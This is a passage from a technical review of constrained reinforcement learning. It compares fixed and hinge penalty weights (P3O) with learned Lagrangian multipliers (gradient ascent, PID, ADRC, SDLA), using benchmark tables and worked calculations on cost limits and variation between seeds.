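| 0.5 | 25 (25) | 25 (25) |
| 1 | 12.5 (6.3) | 25 (25) |
| 20 | 0.6 (0.02) | 25 (25) |

The two columns agree for weights below 0.5 because the cost is then above the limit, where the two penalties differ only by a constant. At weights above 0.5, the fixed penalty keeps lowering the cost, while the hinge penalty stops lowering it at the limit. On this curve, the fixed penalty worked for weights from 0.5 to 0.556, and the hinge penalty works for any weight from 0.5 up.

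This result depends on the hinge's corner at the limit. A squared penalty, (κ/2)·(excess)², has zero slope there, so it barely penalizes small violations and the agent always commits one. On the same curve, an agent trained with a squared penalty of weight 0.1 would settle at a cost of 29.6, and only an infinite weight would bring the cost to exactly 25.

The hinge may also help an agent that has learned to do nothing. A fixed weight lowers the agent's score for every hazard it touches while exploring, whereas the hinge adds no penalty until the average cost passes the limit. This could be why P3O learned to collect items safely on level 2 of the Doom task Remedy Rush, where PPOCost learned to stand still.

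### The price of an oversized κ

A second theorem explains why Zhang and colleagues do not simply set κ to a million. L_R and L_C are averages over states that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. The error this causes in the objective is at most

(1 + κm)·ε·γ·√(2δ)/(1 − γ),

where m is the number of constraints, δ is the average divergence between the two policies and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of δ. If κ doubles, the policy has to stay four times closer to the old one, measured by δ, to keep the same guarantee.

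The bound is too loose to show where the workable range of weights ends. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's divergence cap of 0.01, it comes to about 14(1 + κ)ε for one constraint. The reward part of the objective can never be larger than ε, so even without a penalty the permitted error is about 14 times the largest value that part can take. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

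Two features of the training suggest that learning curves in those experiments should look much the same for all large values of κ, whether or not the first theorem's assumptions hold. When the hinge is active, reward makes up 1/21 of the total weight (just under 5%) at κ = 20 and about 2% at κ = 50, so the update is aimed almost entirely at reducing cost. P3O also uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a larger κ hardly lengthens the step.

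With Adam, a higher κ could also make an agent that keeps crossing the limit learn the task more slowly. With its usual settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. That average stays large for a while after the hinge becomes inactive, so the reward-only steps that follow may be many times smaller than normal.

### How often the hinge switches off

How smoothly P3O approaches the limit depends on whether the hinge can switch off during an update. An update that stays within a divergence of 0.01 can shift the average of a standardized advantage by at most about √(2 × 0.01), or 0.14. Because the excess enters L_C at a hundredth of its size, a policy more than about 14 cost units over the limit cannot bring its forecast to zero in one update, and the penalty stays on throughout. Closer to the limit, the forecast can reach zero partway through, and the remaining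 steps optimize only reward.

This calculation assumes that the code standardizes the cost advantages and leaves the excess, J_C − d, unscaled. The mismatch in units would then make the hinge switch off somewhat too early or too late within an update. It would not move the limit itself, because the excess is measured again at the start of the next round. A fixed weight has no such correction, so if its units are wrong, the final policy ends up at the wrong cost.

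### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on two tasks with one constraint each, using five seeds. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a narrow strip. In PointGather, a robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. The table gives the return, with the cost in brackets.

| Method | AntCircle, limit 50 | PointGather, limit 0.5 |
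|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 (46.2) | 4.57 (0.51) |
| CPO | 214.5 (57.7, over) | 3.11 (0.73, over) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 (27.7) | 3.49 (0.48) |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 (34.5) | 3.14 (0.51) |

P3O had the highest return on both tasks. Its cost of 0.51 on PointGather is nominally over the limit of 0.5, as is FOCOPS's, but the difference is well within the 95% confidence interval of ±0.10. On AntCircle, P3O used 92% of the permitted cost and PPO-Lagrangian 55%, so part of P3O's lead comes from incurring more cost, as the theorem predicts. PPO-Lagrangian also ran with only one setting, a multiplier starting at 1 with a learning rate of 0.05, and another setting might have come closer to the limit.

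In PointGather, the "unconstrained" PPO baseline happens to be PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1, because the agent loses 1 point of reward for every bomb it collects, on top of the separate cost of 1. Zhang and colleagues note that this keeps the agent away from some bombs but still leaves it over the limit. P3O's hinge is therefore added to a linear penalty that was too weak on its own.

The Penalized PPO paper reports that learning is stable over "a wide range of κ". It supports this with plots but gives no table of return and cost for each value, so it is hard to judge how much the results vary with κ or how close the lowest value came to failing.

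The test with different cost limits is more informative for a designer. On AntCircle, P3O met every limit tested and settled close to it, while the baselines stayed further below and overshot more on the way down. A fixed weight could not do this, because the best weight changes with the limit, as the sweeps by Spoor and colleagues showed. P3O's objective contains the limit, so κ only has to exceed the multiplier for the tightest limit.

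They also trained a robot with two constraints, at most 25 units of cost from hazards and at most 20 from pillars. When P3O penalized only one of the two costs, the agent kept that cost under its limit but exceeded the other limit. When P3O penalized both, the agent met both limits, at a lower return. A single κ worked for both constraints because it only has to exceed the largest multiplier. Fixed penalties need a separate weight for each constraint, which is why the grid search by Roy and colleagues grew so quickly. P3O's error bound still rises with the number of constraints, and they tested no more than two.

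### A hinge at every state

The same first author and an overlapping team later used the hinge in a different kind of algorithm. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, the goal is a policy with almost no unsafe steps at all. Their method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), learns from stored past experience. Instead of one penalty on the average cost, it applies a penalty in each state s:

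κ·max(0, Q_c(s, a) − 0.1),

where Q_c is a critic's prediction of the total future cost after taking action a. A second stage then corrects the chosen action before the robot carries it out, using up to 20 small steps that lower the predicted cost.

The team used κ = 5 on all six of their tasks, which include a running ant with a speed limit, a quadrotor following a circle, Safety Gym's PointGoal and a simulated car in traffic. This is better evidence that a single weight transfers between tasks than the two-task comparison in the P3O paper. They varied κ only on speed-limit tasks and the driving task. When κ was too small, the cost sometimes stayed above the limit. Once κ was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical.

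These results are one-sided, as the theorem predicts. But they come from the complete method, whose correction stage can hide a poor κ by repairing unsafe actions afterwards. The paper also recommends a κ above 5 and a grid search for better performance, which suggests that the choice of κ still matters.

One experiment tests the hinge without the correction stage. The table gives the share of unsafe steps at the end of training.

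| Task | No constraint | Hinge only | Hinge and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3% | 5.05% | 0.63% |
| Quadrotor on a circle | 24.2% | 0.49% | 0.09% |

The hinge removes most of the unsafe steps but still exceeds the cost limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady share p of unsafe steps gives a predicted future cost of about 100p, so a limit of 0.1 allows roughly one unsafe step in a thousand. With the hinge alone, the final rate of unsafe steps was about 50 times that on the ant task and about five times that on the quadrotor task.

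Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason. In some states every action may lead to danger, and the multiplier for such a state has no finite value, so no κ is large enough and the theorem does not apply. They also blame errors in the learned critic, which affect any method that relies on predicted cost.

They compared USL with FAC, which learns a separate multiplier for each state. FAC ended with 1.07% unsafe steps on the ant task and 6.33% on the quadrotor task. It was safer than the hinge without correction on the ant task but much less safe on the quadrotor task, so these two results don't clearly show whether a fixed κ or learned multipliers work better.

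### CRAX's version adapts κ

Of CRAX's 24 settings, P3O won eight, more than any other method, and met the cost limit in 71%. However, Tomilin and colleagues adjusted κ during training, starting at 0.01 and multiplying it by 1.1 when the cost was too high and by 0.9 otherwise, up to a maximum of 50. Their κ is therefore a learned multiplier on a hinge, so the results are only indirect evidence about how far a constant κ could vary.

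P3O narrowly failed seven settings, which were Circle and Push at every level and Goal at level 1, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0 against a limit of 25. Its largest violation was 16% over the limit, less than half the size of PPOCost's smallest. A hinge penalty should produce small overshoots, because it gives the agent no reason to keep a margin below the limit, and measurement noise will then put the cost above the limit about half the time. A designer who needs the cost reliably under 25 could set the limit in the training code to about 22.

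Tomilin and colleagues also varied how P3O adapts κ, with three seeds on three level 1 tasks. The entries show return, with cost in brackets.

| κ setting | Goal | Push | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (starts at 0.01, grows by 1.1) | 34.5 (25.2) | 47.9 (25.3) | 31.4 (25.4) |
| Starts at 0.001 | 33.8 (24.4) | 57.1 (25.6) | 66.5 (23.4) |
| Starts at 0.1 | 34.6 (25.0) | 34.0 (24.6) | 76.5 (22.6) |
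| Grows by 1.05 | 33.2 (25.2) | 63.3 (26.2) | 39.9 (30.4) |
| Grows by 1.3 | 33.8 (24.5) | 28.8 (22.5) | 67.5 (21.1) |

On Goal, a hundredfold change in the starting value moved the return by about 2%. On Push, every change that made the penalty arrive later or grow more slowly raised the return, from 28.8 at the fastest growth to 63.3 at the slowest, while the cost changed by less than 4 units. This fits the earlier concern that a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning the task. The first theorem doesn't account for the harm from too large a κ early in training, because it assumes that every update finds its best policy.

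Returns vary more in the Reach column, from 31.4 to 76.5 as the starting value changes, but this variation is probably mostly noise. The lowest return came from the middle value, which is the standard setting, and the same setting earned about three times as much (98.6) in the main comparison with ten seeds.

If each round of training uses 32 minibatches of 1,024 eight-step segments, as the listed settings suggest, a run of 500 million steps has about 1,900 rounds. κ grows by 10% per round, so it makes up for a starting value ten times smaller in about 24 rounds. Such a short delay seems unlikely to double the final return by itself.

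P3O's cost on Reach varied much more when Tomilin and colleagues kept κ fixed and changed PPO's ordinary settings. In these shorter runs of 300 million steps, 6 of 11 configurations exceeded the limit. The standard configuration had a cost of 32.2, which rose to 49.8 with a learning rate five times lower. Reducing the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered the cost from 32.2 to 22.1 and raised the return from 28.9 to 116.4. This improvement is consistent with the theory, since smaller policy changes shrink the error bound. But PPO-Lagrangian improved almost as much from the same change, which suggests a general problem with PPO's settings on this task.

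Plain PPO stays within the limit on Humanoid Height at level 1. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the training of four constrained methods there, including P3O, and none ever exceeded the limit. The hinge should therefore have been inactive and P3O should have behaved like PPO, but PPO earned 5,230 and P3O earned 2,329. κ cannot explain that gap, because it would have been shrinking from 0.01 throughout. Differences between implementations or seeds are more likely explanations, and their effects can evidently be larger than those of κ in the table above.

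P3O's low starting κ allows more violations during training. Of the four methods, it had the largest accumulated violations on every level 1 task except Circle, and its average overshoot on Velocity was larger than the entire cost limit. It also learned faster than both methods with learned multipliers on five of the eight tasks. A constant κ of 20 would presumably reduce early violations and slow early learning somewhat, but CRAX has no run that tests this.

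### Do penalty methods need large, problem-specific weights?

*CSPO* argues that penalty weights in general need careful tuning. It objects to P3O specifically because κ must be sufficiently large and a large κ amplifies errors in the estimated gradients.

The point about size is correct, because κ has to exceed a multiplier that nobody knows before training, so a high value is the safe choice. The point about amplified errors agrees with the second theorem of Zhang and colleagues and, more weakly, with the Push results in CRAX. The need for careful tuning applies much more to fixed linear weights, whose workable range was about 11% wide on the smooth curve above and similarly narrow on Goal in the sweeps by Spoor and colleagues. For P3O, the reported failures are mostly at low values of κ, and both 2022 papers used one value for all their tasks.

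The experiments in *CSPO* do not test the objection either. They run P3O only at κ = 20, the value from the original P3O paper, on all nine tasks. On Hopper, P3O earned a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, compared with 607 at 22.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1,692 at 7.1 for CSPO. A κ of 20 was evidently high enough to keep the cost within the limit on that task. It is unknown whether a smaller κ would have closed the gap in return with CSPO.

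A weight of 20 may also have a different effect in the two papers. The *CSPO* experiments use the OmniSafe library, whose advantage code does not divide the cost advantages by their standard deviation. If OmniSafe's P3O relies on that code, cost advantages with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make κ = 20 act like κ = 2 in standardized units. A designer who copies κ from one code base to another should therefore choose a value on the high side.

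CSPO also has a tuning parameter, α, which sets how strongly an update corrects a violation. It is 0.3 on the four navigation tasks and 0.85 on the five running and swimming tasks. So CSPO's setting was chosen for each family of tasks, while P3O's stayed the same throughout the comparison.

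## Whether learned multipliers remove the tuning

P3O needs one penalty weight, which only has to be large enough. A Lagrangian method doesn't need a fixed weight, but the designer has to choose a rule for updating λ, and that rule has its own settings.

### One step of each update

The usual rule is gradient ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues used η = 0.035 and a starting λ of 0.001. If the limit is 25 and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 40, the excess is 15. λ then rises by 0.035 × 15 = 0.525, to 0.526.

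The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues computes λ afresh in each round:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d. I is the running total of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier round, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D at zero, only the running total remains, and the rule becomes gradient ascent with K_I as its learning rate.

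The table shows both rules over four rounds in which the cost jumps from 20 to 40 and then falls. The PID coefficients, or gains, are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the values that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists for its PID baseline, following OmniSafe's defaults.

| Measured cost | λ, gradient ascent | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|
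| 40 | 0.53 | 1.85 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0 |

The PID multiplier peaks when the cost peaks and is close to zero by the time the cost returns to the limit. The gradient-ascent multiplier peaks only at that point, when the agent no longer needs a stronger penalty. Real PID implementations average the proportional and derivative terms over recent rounds, so they react more gently than the example in the table.

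OmniSafe's gradient ascent probably doesn't follow the printed rule either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an average excess of 3.25 for PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task, counting rounds under the limit as zero. With η = 0.035, those excesses alone should move λ by an average of 0.11 per round, but the measured movement was 0.0075. This is probably because the code passes the excess through the Adam optimizer, which keeps each step near the learning rate whatever the size of the excess. In the example, λ would then rise by about 0.035 instead of 0.525. At a constant excess of 15, λ would reach 4 in eight rounds under the printed rule, but with Adam it would need over 100 rounds, or more than 2 million environment steps at 20,000 steps per round.

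### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

Gradient ascent adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control, so λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost returns to 25, λ is larger than it needs to be, and the cost keeps falling. λ starts to shrink only once the cost is below the limit, and by then it has to shrink a long way. Stooke and colleagues note that the multiplier in their training curves lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as is usual with integral control.

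A small model shows what determines the size of the swings. Suppose the policy always lies on the return–cost frontier F, and its cost c drifts in whichever direction improves the penalized objective, while λ follows gradient ascent at rate α:

dc/dt = F′(c) − λ and dλ/dt = α·(c − d).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²c/dt² − F″(c)·dc/dt + α·(c − d) = 0.

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring with friction. The learning rate α corresponds to the spring's stiffness, and −F″(c), which measures how sharply the frontier bends, corresponds to the friction. The equation is a one-dimensional case of one that Stooke and colleagues take from Platt and Barr (1988).

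With a learned multiplier, the friction that damps swings in the cost is −F″(c). On a straight frontier this is zero, so the cost swings around the limit forever. On the smooth curve from the first section, F(c) = 5√c, it is only 0.01 at the limit. Straight frontiers also leave a fixed weight with no workable range, so they are bad for both approaches. Adding a proportional term of strength β raises the friction to β − F″(c), which damps the swings even on a straight frontier.

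### The settings that replace λ

The multiplier's learning rate matters most. On DoggoGoal2, a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the rate made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but high rates also reduced the return. In a related task, DoggoButton1, a rate of 0.1 made the multiplier swing between extremes, so the agent alternated between pursuing only reward and only safety. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods instead require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe rounds before the penalty takes effect.

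Adding a proportional term made the multiplier's learning rate, K_I, much easier to choose. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation on DoggoGoal2 was indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1, which leaves a thousandfold range of workable values. For K_I below 0.1, the proportional term also reduced total violation during training on all four tasks in the sweeps, which covered the Point, Car and Doggo robots. Each point in these sweeps averages four runs. The gains were tuned by hand and the main sweeps included only two nonzero values of K_P, so the evidence for a wide range is much stronger for K_I than for K_P.

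The derivative term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. It removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. When Stooke and colleagues raised the limit on PointGoal1 from 10 to 35 partway through training, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually to the new limit.

All these settings depend on the scale of the rewards, as a fixed weight does. If every reward grows tenfold, the starting value and all three gains must too, or training will change. Experiments confirmed this: with K_I at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and rewards multiplied by 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively, the learning curves were the same. The gradient scaling described earlier removes this dependence. Stooke and colleagues also tried setting the scale by how far a reward-only or cost-only update would change the policy's behavior, which worked but less uniformly.

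The effective size of a gain also depends on the code base. The CRAX code measures excess cost per time step, so its learning rate of 3 amounts to 0.003 per unit of episode cost on a 1,000-step task and 0.015 on the 200-step Reach task.

A multiplier that starts near zero lets the agent pursue reward first and restrains it later. Spoor and colleagues saw this in their training curves, whereas a fixed λ* gave a slower and more cautious climb. The early freedom can help the agent learn the task, but it is a drawback if accidents during training count. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) defines the main goal of safe exploration as a low total cost over the whole of training, together with a high final return. For that goal, a rough guess at λ* is a better starting value than 0.001.

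### How often training exceeds the limit

In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues tested whether PID control stops the oscillation. They trained six seeds of each method on four Point tasks and measured the share of training steps with cost over the limit of 25 after the agent first reached that limit. The table also gives the best return achieved while the cost was within the limit.

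| Task | Over the limit, gradient ascent | Over the limit, PID | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached it | 18.76 | none |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

PID was much safer on Circle and Push, slightly worse on Button, and failed on Goal. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem into the choice of gains instead of solving it.

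The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used the same tiny gains as the second version of the study. A slow integral term therefore probably explains both the smoother multiplier and the failure on Goal. The results show that badly chosen gains can ruin PID control, but not how hard it is to find good ones.

A multiplier that held the average cost at exactly 25 would exceed the limit in about half of all measurements through noise alone, so the 44.7% share on Circle does not by itself show large swings. Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training should be the main target, since a designer can deploy the best policy from the whole run. That works in a simulator, where violations during training hurt nobody.

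### Steady cost and unsteady return in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on level 1 of Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds per value and a cost limit of 25. The results for the multiplier's settings after 500 million steps follow, with the average cost in brackets.

| Setting | Value | Goal | Push | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, learning rate | 3 (standard) | 34.5 (24.5) | 32.1 (25.2) | 56.8 (24.0) |
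| | 10 | 34.4 (24.9) | 39.4 (25.1) | 50.7 (22.3) |
| | 30 | 34.1 (25.0) | 23.7 (24.9) | 40.6 (28.3) |
| PID, K_P | 1 | 34.8 (28.3) | 37.4 (23.5) | 81.2 (25.4) |
| | 10 (standard) | 34.6 (25.1) | 20.8 (25.2) | 67.9 (24.2) |
| | 30 | 34.2 (25.1) | 30.1 (25.9) | 40.5 (23.2) |
| PID, K_I | 0.001 | 34.3 (25.0) | 38.2 (24.6) | 62.4 (24.2) |
| | 0.1 | 34.2 (24.4) | 36.3 (25.0) | 62.5 (24.4) |

On Goal, a tenfold change in the learning rate moved the return by about 1% and the cost by half a unit. A hundredfold change in K_I had about as little effect. The choice of a fixed weight mattered far more on the same kind of task. Doubling it cut the return by three quarters in the sweep by Spoor and colleagues.

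The finding also holds in sweeps of PPO's ordinary settings. Across those sweeps and the ones above, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and FOCOPS kept cost no more than about 1.5 units above the limit on Goal and Push in every configuration except PID with K_P = 1 on Goal, which had a cost of 28.3. FOCOPS also learns a multiplier. Ji and colleagues describe it as solving for the best constrained policy near the current one and then fitting the neural network to that solution. Results on Reach were less reliable, and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 32.0 there when training gave no bonus for varied actions.

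The return was much less stable. The next table shows Push after 300 million steps. The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for unpredictable actions.

| PPO setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | 50.3 (24.2) |
| Clip range 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | does not use it |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 (24.6) | 4.0 (21.1) | 53.5 (26.4) |
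| Entropy bonus four times larger | 70.1 (25.0) | 69.7 (24.9) | 29.3 (24.8) |
| Learning rate five times lower | 10.1 (24.7) | 8.5 (25.0) | 49.8 (24.6) |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 (25.1) | 58.4 (24.7) | 47.7 (24.9) |

PPO-Lagrangian's return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. This is expected of a feedback rule that adjusts the multiplier using only measured cost. The rule corrects almost anything that pushes the cost off target, but it does not correct a poor return. At a cost of 25, the multiplier gets the same update whether the robot pushes the box well or has barely learned to push it.

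Two of CRAX's other experiments also favor learned multipliers. PPO-Lagrangian adapted to limits of 15, 25 and 35 on every task, and tightening the limit by 10 reduced return far more than loosening it by 10 increased it. The PID method exceeded the limit by less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every level 1 task where either exceeded it. This difference isn't visible in the final costs. On Velocity, for example, both methods exceeded the limit earlier in training but ended within it.

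### Two redesigns from 2026

Zhang and colleagues base their rule on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It replaces the limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls to d at a speed set by c_r. If the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, and c_r is 0.1 per round, the target is about 51 after 10 rounds and 26 after 50. The rule also estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything other than λ, such as noise and the agent's own learning, and adjusts λ to cancel it. A gain ω_o sets how fast this estimate adapts, and the program computes a lower bound for ω_o from how sharply the measured cost has been changing.

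Substituting in the estimate gives a PID rule on the distance from the moving target, with gains built from ω_o and two constants, k_ap and k_ad. With ω_o = 1, the standard k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01 give an integral gain of 0.1 and a derivative gain of about 1. The PID baseline used 0.01 for both gains, so some of the improvement may come from stronger gains that an ordinary PID rule could also have used.

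The improvement with ADRC is large. On RacecarGoal, where a small racing car has to reach goals, PPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 during 81% of training with gradient ascent, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. The average cost over training was 54, 49 and 30, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid brittle tuning, and every value they tried in three sweeps beat both baselines. The choice of value still mattered, though. With PPO on the same task, lowering k_ap from 1 to 0.01 cut the share of training over the limit from 70% to 20%, and the share ranged from 33% to 63% for values of c_r between 0.05 and 0.25. The safest setting had an average cost of 15, well under the limit, so part of its safety came from a wide margin. The sweep tables omit the return, so they don't show any loss of return from that margin.

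*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes the multiplier's learning rate altogether. An exact solution for λ would jump from 0 to its largest allowed value as the cost crosses the limit. The new method, SDLA, adds terms that turn this jump into a smooth curve, and a short numerical search finds the best λ from the current batch in each round. Between its bounds of 0 and 10, the answer satisfies

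λ = β·(c + m − d),

where c is the average cost and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. A temperature τ sets how much more. In the standard setup β is 0.1 and τ is 1.

If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and λ is above zero whenever the cost exceeds half the limit. The penalty therefore starts before any violation, which explains much of the safety. SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training rounds on Ant and 13.0% on Walker2d, compared with 38.7% and 41.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. Its λ changed about ten times as much per round as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a steady cost evidently does not require a steady multiplier. The return on Ant was nearly the same, 3,200 against 3,206.

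SDLA also used one setting of β and τ for 18 combinations of task and level in the HASARD suite. It was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18, and it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. The baselines were archived runs, so differences in code may account for some of the gap. On Ant, values of β from 0.1 upwards, including infinity, changed the return by less than 4%, and the cost stayed under the limit.

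But choosing β raises the same problem as choosing a fixed weight. The rule keeps no running total, so the cost need not settle at the limit. Its optimality result requires β to equal λ* divided by m, which the designer can't work out without knowing λ*. Suppose again that every episode has the same cost and ignore discounting. At β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the agent on the frontier F(c) = 5√c would settle at a cost of about 15.7 and a return of 19.8, although a return of 25 was possible within the limit. With all rewards ten times larger, it would settle at a cost of about 34, over the limit. Standardizing the reward advantages would reduce this effect. In the experiments, costs were below the limit, at 14 to 20 against 25 on the velocity tasks and 12.8 against 50 on level 1 of HASARD's Armament Burden.

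### The tuning that remains

Learned multipliers have more settings than a fixed penalty, which has only λ. PPO-Lagrangian needs a learning rate and a starting value for λ. PID control adds two gains and the amount of smoothing, ADRC has k_ap, k_ad and c_r, and SDLA has β, τ and an upper bound on λ. These settings are easier to choose because their workable ranges are much wider. The range is tenfold or more for the multiplier's learning rate on CRAX's Goal task and a thousandfold for K_I with a proportional term on DoggoGoal2, compared with about 13% for the fixed weight on Goal in Spoor and colleagues' sweep. A learned multiplier also carries over to a new cost limit without a new search.

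PPO's own settings need tuning under either approach, but with a fixed weight, changing them may mean tuning λ again. On Push, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed near the limit after the clip range was narrowed, with no change to the multiplier's settings. The same change would have shifted the frontier for an agent with a fixed weight, and λ* would probably have moved with it.

The practical danger with a learned multiplier is that the designer stops tuning too early. Oscillation from gradient ascent is easy to see in the cost curve, and a proportional term usually fixes it. But an agent with a return of 4.7 has the same flat cost curve as one with a return of 81.2, so the designer needs some other indication of what return is possible. On Push with the standard settings, FOCOPS got a return of 50, twice that of PPO-Lagrangian, which would have been enough to show that PPO-Lagrangian's settings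 needed work.

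## Differences between random seeds

Most of the results so far are averages over several seeds, but a designer normally deploys one policy from one training run. Two runs with the same weight start from different random network parameters and train on different random layouts, so they can end with very different costs. A weight that gives an average cost of 24 may still produce many runs above a limit of 25.

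### Spread at the tuned weight

In the second version of their sweep, now titled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor and colleagues report standard deviations over ten seeds, which measure how far a typical run lies from the average. The table shows the standard deviations for final cost. The stricter limit is 10 on the first four tasks and 25 on the last four, and the looser limit is 25 on the first four and 400 on the last four.

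| Task | Fixed λ*, stricter | Gradient ascent, stricter | PID, stricter | Fixed λ*, looser | Gradient ascent, looser | PID, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Goal | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Button | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| Push | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Hopper | 6.3 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 199 | 35 | 45 |
| Walker2d | 3.8 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 319 | 59 | 25 |
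| HalfCheetah | 3.0 | 15.1 | 28.3 | 428 | 191 | 62 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 296 | 163 | 132 |

Fixed weights did worst on the velocity tasks at a limit of 400. On HalfCheetah the mean cost was 283.79, with a standard deviation of 427.59. Episode cost ranges from 0 to 1,000, so the standard deviation for that mean can be at most about 450. It can get this close to the maximum only if nearly every run has either a very low or a very high cost. For example, three runs with a cost of about 920 and seven with a cost of about 10 would give almost the same mean and standard deviation.

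The returns fit this too. Three runs at 6,950 and seven at 2,860 would average 4,087 with a standard deviation of about 1,900, close to the reported 4,089 and 1,972. A return of 6,950 would match unconstrained PPO's results in OmniSafe's tests. So three runs probably trained as if there were no penalty, seven stayed far below the limit, and none ended near 400. Yet judged by averages alone, the fixed weight performed best in this setting.

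The gradient scaling described earlier makes such a split likely, because small random differences may determine which way a run drifts. A learned multiplier corrects each run separately.

On Ant at a limit of 25, the fixed weight's return was −2,602 ± 6,697, while the standard deviations for gradient ascent and PID were 23 and 73. One bad run cannot explain this spread, because if the other nine had earned about 3,000, the bad one would need a return near −53,000, and the standard deviation would be almost 18,000. The reported figures imply that about half of the ten runs collapsed. The average cost of the ten runs was 0.5, so a designer who checked only safety would have approved them. Learned multipliers can also fail this way, as PID did on Ant at a limit of 400, where its return was 2,204 ± 4,392.

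### Where fixed weights vary less

Cost varied more across seeds under the fixed weight than under gradient ascent in 11 of the 16 settings, but less than under PID in 9. It varied least under the fixed weight on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant at a limit of 25. This is mostly because those runs ended with average costs of 0.5 to 4.8, and cost cannot fall below zero.

The two methods are more evenly matched on return, which varied less between seeds with the fixed weight than with gradient ascent in half of the settings. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, the standard deviation of return was 67 for the fixed weight and 541 for gradient ascent. On Circle at the same limit, it was 1.1 and 10.3. Nine runs with returns of about 45 and one with a return of about 13 would give a standard deviation of about 10.3, so one gradient-ascent run on Circle probably failed.

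A method whose cost varies less between seeds can still exceed the limit more often. On Goal with a cost limit of 25, both methods had an average cost of 25.5, with a standard deviation of 0.56 for gradient ascent and 1.82 for the fixed weight. If the costs are roughly normal, about 82% of the gradient-ascent runs and 60% of the fixed-weight runs exceeded the limit, although the gradient-ascent runs exceeded it by less.

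*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a wider gap between seeds on a simulated racing track. Some seeds of its baselines, which include PPO-Lagrangian and PID control, exceeded the limit by a factor of two while others stayed within it.

Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run either. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two sets of simulated driving agents with the same settings, using a learned multiplier and a reward bonus from an image model. The share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit differed between the sets by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, it differed by 11.5 points on the four seeds the sets had in common, close to the 12.2-point improvement the researchers were trying to measure.

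### From an average to a single run

Suppose the final cost across seeds is roughly normal, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 5. That standard deviation is close to the median for gradient ascent across the eight tasks at a limit of 25. The limit is then 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, so about 42% of runs exceed it. For 95% of runs to comply, the limit must be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean has to fall to about 16.8 (25 − 1.645 × 5).

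Variation between seeds can eliminate the workable range of weights. On the earlier smooth curve, F(c) = 5√c, weights from 0.5 to 0.556 kept the average cost within 25 and the return within 10% of the best. In the table, 95% of runs must stay within the cost limit, rather than just the average, and the spread between runs is assumed to be the same at every weight.

| Standard deviation of cost | Highest mean cost allowed | Lowest weight | Workable range |
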